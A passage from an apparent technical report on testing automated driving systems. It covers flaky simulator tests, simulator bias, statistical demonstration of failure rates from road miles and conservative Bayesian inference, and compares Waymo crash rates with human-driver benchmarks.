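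The load is roughly the share of the computer's processing capacity in use, which the team raised artificially to as much as 95%. Deviations grew with the load and jumped after collisions. In one test, the disturbance spread about five seconds later to a car that was not in the crash. The team brought the deviations below 1 centimetre by discarding everything after a collision and every run at more than 75% load, without repairing the simulator itself. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced but did not remove the variation at high load. Tying the simulator to particular processor cores gave only a 2% improvement.

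Their tolerance is also weaker than it looks. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three strayed by more than about 10 centimetres. Chance and colleagues rightly recommend many repeats because of this, since at that rate 100 repeats would have a 74% probability of containing no such run. They also report the largest deviation because an average could hide rare errors, but the deviation they use is a standard deviation, which also averages over runs. If 997 runs agree exactly and three are off by 10 centimetres in the same direction, the standard deviation is 0.55 centimetres, and the simulator meets the tolerance. A tester who cares about rare failures should also look at the worst run.

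### When the verdict changes too

Variation in a car's path doesn't always produce flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, because a car that stops 5 centimetres further on may still pass. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted flaky tests in five combinations of simulator and driving software. They generated 1,000 random tests for each combination, or 100 for the slowest, and ran each test ten times. They fixed every random seed they could identify from the simulators' documentation.

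The table shows the percentage of tests whose verdict changed at least once. Pylot divides the driving task among several neural networks and a conventional controller, while Transfuser uses a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. BeamNG is another driving simulator.

| Simulator and driving software | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from objects | Reaching the destination |
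|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, same autopilot on an empty road | 1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The tests in the last two rows used the same simulator and autopilot, but lane-keeping verdicts changed in 67% of tests in a small town with other traffic and in only 1% of those on an empty single-lane road. A flakiness rate therefore applies to the whole test set-up, not just to the simulator.

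Amini and colleagues found that the neural networks in Pylot and Transfuser always gave the same output for the same input, so they attribute flaky tests to the simulators or to the timing between the simulators and the driving software. Both simulators also added random noise to every camera image. This noise is intentional and realistic, but it can make tests flaky if the seed doesn't control it.

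When a test's results vary between runs, a tester often can't tell by watching which runs to believe. Two members of the team watched videos of 40 such tests. In one, the streets vanished from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, every run looked like ordinary driving, even though the results differed. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

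### CARLA and MetaDrive

Osikowicz and colleagues have since tested two later releases of CARLA. They first tested version 0.9.10.1 in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025). TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, drove 128 scenarios of about five minutes, ten times each, and the results varied in 40 of them, or 31%. In the follow-up study, a newer version of TransFuser++ drove 220 scenarios in CARLA 0.9.15, and the results varied in 96, or 44%. The increase doesn't show that CARLA became less repeatable, because the follow-up also used different scenarios, which were routes of about 150 metres, each built around one dangerous event.

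Both percentages probably overstate how often a verdict changes, because the team counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety rule differed between runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second counts as flaky, although it fails both times. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Amini and colleagues. On the other hand, ten runs will miss more than half of the scenarios that go wrong only once in 20 runs.

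The most variable scenario in the 2025 study shows that collision counts can be unreliable. Because of a software bug, the car drove straight through a street barrier in all ten runs, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. In the most variable cases of the follow-up study, the driving itself varied between runs. In one motorway scenario, a car on the right cuts in front of the automated car. In some runs, the other car accelerated ahead first and caused a severe crash that ended the drive. In others, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the automated car recovered from a milder collision and finished the route. Ten runs of this scenario produced six different sets of violations.

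Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor data and driving commands from two runs of each scenario, step by step, to find out where the differences began. In CARLA, the two runs differed in all 220 scenarios, and in 217 of them the first difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor data. The driving software can't have caused a difference that appears in the sensor data before any commands have differed, so the team concludes that most of the differences start when CARLA sets up the scenario.

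They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 seconds. The measure multiplies the similarities of all the steps so far, so it can fall this low even if the two runs look much alike at any given moment. At 20 steps a second, with one set of sensor data and one set of commands per step, 12 seconds give 480 factors, and their product is 10% if each factor is 99.5%.

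MetaDrive, a simpler open-source simulator, did far better. None of 200 scenarios had varying results in 2025, and only 3 of 1,000 did in the follow-up. These results are consistent, because a rate of 3 in 1,000 leaves a 55% chance of finding none in 200 scenarios. The team had called MetaDrive fully deterministic in 2025, but in the follow-up 71 of 1,500 scenarios produced at least slightly different data when rerun. MetaDrive's scenarios have no pedestrians or cyclists, and a small network drove using only lidar data. As with BeamNG's empty road, the tests that repeated well had the least in them. A developer who needs to test whether a camera detects pedestrians at dusk can't simply switch to MetaDrive.

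### Reruns and what they cost

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before relying on it, by running at least 30 random scenarios at least ten times each. At five minutes a run, the minimum takes 25 hours. Ideally, testers would also repeat every scenario in the main experiment and compare the results statistically. Amini and colleagues' tests of Pylot took 5.6 minutes a run, so running 1,000 scenarios ten times each amounted to about 39 days of computing.

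Reruns find failures that single runs miss. With Pylot, 66 of 1,000 scenarios led to a collision with another vehicle in at least one of ten runs, counting any approach to within half a metre as a collision. Running 1,000 scenarios once each found only 19. But the ten runs took ten times as long, and running 10,000 different scenarios once each could be expected to find about 190 failures in the same time. As on the test track, repeats are more useful for studying a particular failure than for finding new ones.

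Amini and colleagues' results for CARLA's built-in autopilot are hard to believe. They report collisions in 645 of 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, but in none with single runs. In their count of flaky tests, however, only 66 of 1,000 scenarios had a collision in some runs but not others. If the scenarios were comparable, nearly 580 of the 645 must have had a collision in every run, and a single run would have been enough to reveal them.

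The same team trained a classifier to predict from one run whether a test's measurements would vary noticeably, so that testers could rerun only the tests likely to vary. For Pylot, it identified 76% of such tests, and 92% of its warnings were correct. A search that used these predictions needed 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, but the worst cases it found were less severe than those found by running every test ten times. Training the classifier had already required ten runs of each of 1,000 scenarios. Amini and colleagues doubt that a classifier trained on one pair of simulator and driving software would work for another.

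### Asking a second simulator

If a failure occurs in only one simulator, that simulator may have caused it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) therefore runs each test in two simulators while searching for failures. Its program, MultiSim, generates roads with different bends for a lane-keeping system to drive. It then varies the roads on which the car comes closest to leaving its lane in both simulators, and gives less priority to roads on which the simulators disagree.

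The team used three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity) and treated a failure as valid if it didn't depend on the simulator. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%. A drawback of MultiSim is that it has to run every road in each simulator. To save some of these runs, the team added a model that predicts when the simulators will disagree and skips those roads.

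Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two simulators that both leave out glare will agree that a car drives safely into a low sun. If only one simulator models wet roads well, a real failure in the rain will look like an error in that simulator, and the search will move away from it. Tests can also remain flaky when two simulators are used. If a scenario fails in half of the runs in each simulator, single runs will agree half the time by chance, and both will fail only a quarter of the time. Sorokin and colleagues tested only lane keeping, where the test scenario is little more than the shape of the road.

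### Shortening a test that fails only sometimes

A failure may appear after a long simulated drive, most of which is irrelevant to it. Engineers can use delta debugging to find the relevant part. The method cuts the test into pieces, removes some and runs the rest. If the failure still occurs, the shorter test replaces the longer one. The process repeats until the failure no longer occurs when any single remaining piece is removed.

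Delta debugging works only if one run shows whether the failure is still there. Suppose a car fails in 30% of the runs of a certain drive, and an engineer removes ten irrelevant minutes from it. One run of the shorter test will pass 70% of the time, and the engineer will then wrongly conclude that those ten minutes mattered. Running it ten times reduces the chance of this mistake to about 3%, but delta debugging tries many shortened tests, and each would then need ten runs.

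Valle and colleagues start from such a method, which runs every candidate repeatedly and checks statistically whether it reproduces the same type of failure. They then develop faster variants. One proceeds on provisional results, stores the intermediate versions and repeats runs only for confirmation. Another also tries to start the shortened test at a moment when the simulated surroundings are stable. They tested the methods on the ROS rover and on lift-control software from the manufacturer Orona. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the control software uses a randomised search to assign lifts to calls.

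They report that the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones, presumably because chance events had less time to change the course of the run. The shortened tests are therefore better for finding and confirming a repair, but they can no longer help to estimate a failure rate. They were selected and cut to fail often, whereas the failure probability per scenario refers to scenarios drawn at random from the operational profile.

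### Repeatable and wrong

Even if all these remedies worked perfectly, they would only make the simulator give the same result on every run. Chance and colleagues call this precision and distinguish it from accuracy, which is how closely the average result matches reality. They call the shortfall in accuracy the reality gap. A deterministic simulator can have a constant error, like the lidar that always read 30 centimetres too far, and reruns won't reveal it.

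This problem especially affects perception, because the simulator has to generate the signals that the sensors would receive. For example, a programmer might use one formula to weaken every lidar reflection according to the rainfall rate. In every run, that formula would weaken the reflections from the Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's three targets in the same way, although the real reflections changed in different ways.

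The noise that simulators add to camera images can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car fails to brake only after three misses in a row. If independent noise in each frame causes the misses, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 1,000. But if the cause is glare or dirt on the lens, which lasts much longer than three frames, the chance is nearly 1 in 10. A simulator with independent noise would therefore underestimate the danger almost a hundredfold, and rerunning it with the same seeds would reproduce the same underestimate.

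Sorokin and colleagues' experiments indirectly measure how far simulated driving can be from reality. The same neural network steered a car along the same 70-metre road with three bends in all three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. On a real road, the car would either stay in its lane or leave it, so at least one simulator must be wrong. The average of 47% for single simulators suggests that such disagreements are common, since more than half of the failures found in one simulator depended on that simulator. But these experiments compare simulators only with one another, so they don't show which one is closest to a real road. They also don't separate errors in the images from errors in how the simulated car responds to steering.

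### Risk Estimation Fidelity

To find out how wrong a simulator is about risk, someone has to compare it with real driving. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure for this purpose, called Risk Estimation Fidelity. It splits the difference between the risk estimated on the road and the risk estimated in simulation into two sampling errors and a simulator bias. Let r be the true rate of near misses per scenario on the road and s the true rate in the simulator, which an engineer could learn only from unlimited runs. If R and S are the rates measured in limited tests, then

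R − S = (R − r) + (r − s) + (s − S)

The term R − r is the sampling error on the road, s − S is the sampling error in the simulator, and r − s is the simulator's bias.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, 17 near misses occurred in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The measured rates are 3.4% and 2.25%, so the simulator appears to miss about a third of the risk. The difference is 1.15 percentage points, but chance may account for some or all of it. If the scenarios are independent, the standard error is 0.81 points for the road and 0.33 for the simulator. Together they give

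√(0.81² + 0.33²) = 0.88

A 95% confidence interval for the bias therefore runs from about −0.6 to 2.9 points, so the simulator may overstate performance badly or understate it slightly.

The next table shows how more tests would narrow this interval if the measured rates stayed the same.

| Road scenarios | Simulated scenarios | 95% interval for the bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | −0.6 to 2.9 |
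| 500 | 200,000 | −0.4 to 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 to 1.3 |

Running a hundred times as many simulated scenarios would hardly help, because 86% of the variance comes from the small road sample. Ten times as many road scenarios would be enough to show that the simulator underestimates the risk. More tests of both kinds reduce the two sampling errors towards zero and so let us measure the bias more precisely, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

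Unintended variation in the simulator is part of the simulated sampling error, and reruns can average it out. In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, rerunning a scenario always gives the same result, so only new scenarios or new seeds can reduce the sampling error. If the simulated scenarios come from a different mix of conditions than the road scenarios, that mismatch is part of the bias, even if the simulator reproduces every scenario faithfully.

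Simulated perception can be unrealistic even when the overall bias is small, because errors can cancel out. Suppose that near misses occur in 1% of road scenarios by day and 5% at dusk. A simulator with overly aggressive drivers and overly clear images at dusk gives 3% for both. If half of the scenarios take place at dusk, the overall road rate is also 3%, so the bias is zero. But a fleet that encounters 80% of its scenarios at dusk will have near misses in 4.2% of all its scenarios, while the simulator still predicts 3%. An engineer who compared the rates for day and dusk separately would notice both errors, but would need enough road scenarios from each.

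## How much can passed tests and miles driven show?

Seventeen near misses in 500 road scenarios give a rough estimate of how often near misses happen. Fatal crashes are so much rarer that a test fleet can drive for years without one, and its developer still won't know whether the cars kill more people per mile than human drivers do.

### Failure rates per scenario and per mile

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability per scenario, θ, as the chance that the system fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational profile. If Op(x) is the probability of meeting scenario x in service, then

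θ = sum over all x of Op(x) × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. On a track, the same scenario can end either way, so F(x) could also be a probability between 0 and 1. "Failure" can mean a fatality, a crash or a near miss, provided that the analyst keeps to one meaning.

The failure probability per mile applies the same idea to distance. Zhao and colleagues treat a long drive as a series of scenarios drawn from the operational profile, so they can convert between failure probabilities per scenario and per mile. A car that meets five scenarios a mile and fails in one scenario out of 50 million fails about once in 10 million miles. The accuracy of the conversion depends on the rule for deciding where one scenario ends and the next begins.

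A forecast of k failures in n independent scenarios involves both kinds of uncertainty:

P(k failures) = ∫ [ C(n,k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ] f(θ) dθ

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of n. The expression in square brackets describes chance (aleatoric uncertainty), since even someone who knew θ exactly couldn't predict which scenarios would end in failure. The distribution f(θ) describes what the assessor knows about the rate (epistemic uncertainty). *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* makes the same distinction: the aleatory probability of a dangerous failure is generally unknown, so the assessor works with an epistemic probability that reflects the evidence. Test results narrow f(θ) but don't make the next outcome less random.

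The size of the fleet determines which kind matters more:

variance of k = n × mean of θ(1 − θ) + n² × variance of θ

Suppose an assessor thinks that rates of 0.5 and 1.5 crashes per million scenarios are equally likely. Over a million scenarios, chance contributes a standard deviation of 1 crash to the total, and ignorance of the rate contributes 0.5. Over 100 million scenarios, these standard deviations grow to 10 and 50 crashes.

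### The 3/p rule

The 299 clean runs needed to reject a failure rate of 1% are one case of a general rule. For a small failure rate p, the probability of n independent passes in a row is close to exp(−pn). At 95% confidence this has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / p = 2.996 / p ≈ 3 / p

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The best-known application of the rule comes from Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a research organisation. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* quotes their result that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more than about one per 100 million miles. The rule gives 1.09 per 100 million for that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The RAND report mentions 1.3 million miles of automated test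 driving between 2009 and 2015, with 11 crashes.

Safety on more common events takes much less driving to assess. If human drivers average 3.85 million km between collisions, an automated fleet needs to drive about 11.6 million km without a collision to show that it does at least as well. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its baseline. They caused about one crash every 30,829 miles, so a driverless fleet on the same streets would have to drive 92,355 miles without causing one. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the fleet would have to drive about 510,000 miles without causing one.

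A car that only just meets the target will probably fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a fatality. Its chance of passing is 5% at exactly the human fatality rate, 22% at half that rate, and 74% at a tenth of it.

Passing a test at 95% confidence also doesn't mean that a car has a 95% probability of meeting the target. Berk and colleagues imagine that 20% of the systems submitted for testing meet the target, and that half of those pass. Of the systems that don't meet it, 5% pass by luck. Out of 100 systems, 10 good ones and 4 bad ones pass, so nearly 30% of the released systems are not safe enough. Berk and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods partly because these give the probability that a system meets the target, which is what engineers want to know.

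### What one failure does to the claim

Jäger and colleagues use a formula that also covers tests with failures. The table applies it to Kalra and Paddock's target at 95% confidence.

| Fatalities during the test | Multiple of 1/p | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,556 |

If one fatality occurs within the 275 million miles, the developer can claim only a rate below 1.73 per 100 million miles, well above the target of 1.09. A developer who always extends the test by 160 million miles after one fatality, and claims the target rate if there is no second, gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. A car exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the developer should choose the stopping rule before the test begins.

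A fleet can have some failures and still support a safety claim if it has driven far enough. Jäger and colleagues counted 21 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco up to February 2024, and judged from the reports that the automated car had caused five. The fleet had driven about 1.24 million miles. With five failures, the formula gives at least 118,000 miles between crashes caused by the cars, nearly four times the human figure. If two of the five carried a meaningful risk of injury, the distance between such crashes is at least 197,000 miles, compared with 170,000 for human drivers. This second margin is narrow, and it depends on the team's judgement of who caused each crash and how serious it could have been.

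### The limits of testing for ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before automated cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they first took it up because some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

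Bayesian reasoning doesn't escape the problem if the assessor knows little beforehand. Suppose all failure rates seem equally plausible at first, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

So a system that has survived a million hours has only an even chance of surviving a million more. For a 95% chance, the test must be 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. A fleet in service soon drives much further than the test cars did.

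*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also examines the usual alternatives to direct testing. Reliability growth models predict future reliability from how failures have declined as engineers fixed faults. Structural models calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, which requires data on how often the parts fail together. Engineers also argue less formally from good development practice, though nobody knows what failure rate a given practice produces. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all this evidence supports stronger claims, but still not strong enough, and that engineers have to accept that no solution yet exists for complex software.

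Jäger and colleagues' study of Waymo's test cars shows why extrapolating from past improvement is risky for perception. They examined disengagements, in which the test driver or the system ended automated driving. Disengagements caused by software discrepancies fell markedly after about six months, but the standard growth model fitted them too poorly for forecasting. Disengagements caused by perception errors didn't fall over time, and they became more frequent in cars that had driven more than about 18,000 miles.

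The usual target for cars, one fatality per 100 million miles, is easier to reach than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. At 25 miles an hour, it equals 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, a rate 250 times as high. A large commercial fleet can drive the 275 million miles, but only after someone has decided to release it. Littlewood and Strigini's argument therefore applies most strongly to the release decision.

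### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian analysis can combine road test results with what engineers already know, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, which describes the assessor's beliefs before the test. Strigini objects that the common advice to use a standard mathematical curve for the prior makes engineers pretend to know more than they do and can lead to seriously optimistic errors.

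Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a full prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) presents a version for road tests. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains, the assessor states only a confidence q that the fatality rate is below some goal g, and the lowest rate that is realistically achievable. Many prior distributions fit these two statements. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so the result does not overstate confidence if the two statements are true.

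Let the goal g be stricter than p, the rate that the developer wants to demonstrate. After n miles without a fatality, the worst case is easy to find. It puts the probability q on g itself, because any lower rate would explain the clean record better. It puts the rest just above p, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a fatality by now. The confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then

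c = q exp(−gn) / [ q exp(−gn) + (1 − q) exp(−pn) ]

Setting c to 95% and solving for the distance gives

n = ln( 19(1 − q) / q ) / (p − g)

The table shows the fatality-free miles needed, in millions, when p is 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles.

| Prior confidence q | Goal 100 times stricter than p | Goal 10 times stricter | Goal twice as strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 | 524 | 943 |
| 50% | 273 | 300 | 540 |
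| 80% | 144 | 159 | 286 |
| 90% | 69 | 76 | 137 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also compares 69 million miles with RAND's 275 million. Strigini likewise writes that an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs a quarter of the miles that RAND's method requires, while one who starts with 10% needs more. For the strictest goal in the table, the two methods require about the same distance when the prior confidence is 50%.

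The result depends heavily on the prior confidence. Lowering it from 90% to 80% doubles the required test distance, and at 95% the assessor needs no road test. So the safety case has to justify the 90% as carefully as the mileage. Strigini suggests basing the prior confidence on evidence such as simulation tests and simple safety monitors with strong assurance. But Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that finding suitable priors for automated vehicles, and translating them into beliefs about the failure rate, remained an open problem.

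The worst case can also be too pessimistic. In it, any car that misses the goal has a fatality rate only slightly above p, which makes such a car as hard as possible to detect. If engineers could show that a flawed car would have a fatality rate ten times p, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need only about 7 million miles instead of 69 million.

After a fatality, the lower limit on the rate matters. The worst case now puts the probability q on that limit, because the lower the rate, the less likely a fatality was. If the limit is a thousandth of p, an assessor who started with 90% confidence needs about 700 million miles with only one fatality to reach 95%. If it is a millionth of p, the distance is 1.3 billion miles, three times what the conventional formula requires. Lowering the assumed limit therefore nearly doubles the required distance, although nobody can check by driving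 whether cars could be that safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* reports that after 43 fatalities the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods.

Strigini also proposes asking only how likely the fleet is to avoid a mishap over its next stretch of driving. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the mishap rate is negligible, and the fleet completes some distance without a mishap. Even in the worst case, it then has roughly a 94% chance of driving another five times that distance without one. One car-year without a mishap would support five more, and those six would support another thirty. Strigini calls this "bootstrapping" confidence, and it resembles how companies already expand their fleets. The public bears the risk that the initial 90% was wrong, and the fleet may be large before anyone finds out.

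All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, and the simple versions also assume that test results are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose results may be correlated.

### Chosen scenarios or ordinary miles?

Most of a 275-million-mile test would be uneventful, so developers prefer to run scenarios they expect to be difficult. Zhao and colleagues examine whether testing on these scenarios makes a car safer than testing on the same number from ordinary driving. They draw on an older comparison of two software testing methods, one that divides the possible inputs into categories and one that samples inputs as they occur in use.

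In their simplest model, the car has one flaw, which causes failures at the rate θ. If a test reveals the flaw, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new one. Ordinary driving through t scenarios misses the flaw with probability (1 − θ)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate afterwards is

θ (1 − θ)ᵗ

For chosen scenarios, the tester divides the ODD into categories and runs tᵢ tests in category i. If each test there reveals the flaw with probability dᵢ, the expected rate is

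θ (1 − d₁)^t₁ (1 − d₂)^t₂ …

When every category reveals the flaw equally often, chosen scenarios lead to a safer car only if they reveal it more often than ordinary driving does (d > θ). Picking difficult situations doesn't guarantee this, because a tester who concentrates on heavy rain may rarely trigger a flaw that appears in bright sun.

If only one category contains the flaw, the method that puts more tests into that category is more likely to detect it. Suppose the tester divides 100,000 tests equally among 100 categories, 1% to each, and the flaw causes one failure in 100,000 scenarios in service. Within the flawed category, both methods sample scenarios as they occur in service. The table shows the probability that the tests miss the flaw.

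| Flawed category's share of service | Ordinary driving | Chosen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 10% | 37% | 90% |

Testing chosen scenarios is far better than ordinary driving at revealing a flaw in a rare category, such as pedestrians pushing bicycles across unlit roads, because the tester runs 1,000 examples instead of about 100. For a common category, such as following another car, ordinary driving is more likely to reveal the flaw because it includes about 10,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues name the wrong method as safer in their last sentence on the second case, but their inequality gives the result stated here.

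Counting the flaws that each method finds can therefore mislead. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many such faults may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years.

Estimating the remaining failure rate from chosen scenarios requires knowing how common they are in service:

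θ = Op₁θ₁ + Op₂θ₂ + …

Here Opᵢ is the share of service scenarios in category i, and θᵢ is the failure rate within it. Suppose a car fails 5% of its tests with dark-clad pedestrians at dusk, and such scenarios make up 2% of those in service. These scenarios then contribute 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the car passes 3,000 tests sampled from the other 98%, those scenarios could still contribute almost as much under the 3/p rule. A tester who runs only difficult scenarios learns nothing about the contribution from the other 98%.

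Zhao and colleagues associate testing in chosen scenarios with finding faults, and driving ordinary miles with deciding whether to accept a system, though they allow exceptions both ways. If testers pick the worst cases within a category, they also have to correct for how rare those cases are.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, not freeways, and counts every crash that meets its definitions, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same areas, weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

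The table gives the approximate counts behind Waymo's percentages. The intervals, calculated from those counts, allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
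| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The benchmark is less certain than these intervals suggest. Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human injury crash rate accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the correction, that under-reporting may vary between cities, and that it lacks the traffic data to adjust for the time of day.

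Independent researchers have reached a similar overall conclusion using a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared that number with police-reported crashes of human drivers, without estimating how many human crashes went unreported. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had the lower crash rate.

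| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| With a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

The two comparisons agree on injury crashes overall but seem to disagree about cyclists, mainly because their human benchmarks differ. Teoh and colleagues' human drivers had 0.05 crashes with cyclists per million miles, whereas Waymo's benchmark has about 0.24 with injuries. San Francisco shows a similar gap, with 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data and 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to dense districts, while Teoh and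 colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

Waymo's 7 crashes with pedestrians over 271 million miles are still significantly fewer than the 23 expected under Teoh and colleagues' lower benchmarks. Its 9 crashes with cyclists are also fewer than the expected total of about 14, but chance could explain that difference, so the evidence for a lower crash rate with cyclists depends on the choice of benchmark.

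Fatal crashes remain too rare to show whether Waymo's fleet is safer than human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' study, Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, with a 33% chance of none. The fleet has since driven nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but not without a fatality. *Data*, a 2026 news report about Waymo in Phoenix, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

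One fatal crash in 271 million miles would be significantly fewer than human drivers have by one benchmark, but not by another. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths on all roads, and even one death would be too many to show a lower rate. Teoh and colleagues count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on surface streets, at about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about six in 271 million miles. One would be significantly fewer than that, but two would not. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result on fatalities. It also has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

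The claim to be safer than the average human driver is limited, because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that it also includes older cars without modern safety equipment. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly answers this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of newer cars and 92% fewer than human drivers overall. Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

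The results apply to one company. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report crashes, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often crashes happen. The paper also describes an earlier comparison by Kusano and co-workers over 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

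Crash counts measure the whole system in traffic, including route planning, remote assistants, brakes and other drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another crash, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway, where it stopped in a lane, and two other vehicles collided near it. A better pedestrian detector would have prevented few, if any, of these crashes.

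The totals can also hide a change in perception performance. Suppose perception errors caused 5 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and a software update had doubled that number. The total would have been 188, but chance alone could easily move it by 25 in either direction. Many perception errors also cause no crash, because the car is moving slowly, another sensor detects the object, or the pedestrian steps back. To estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians, engineers have to count the misses directly.

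## When do test results misstate the failure rate in service?

A detector's miss rate in service can be several times its miss rate on the test data, even if every miss in the test was counted correctly. This is because estimating one rate from the other assumes that the test conditions resemble those in service, the samples are independent, the recorded ground truth is correct, and neither the detector nor its surroundings change after the test.

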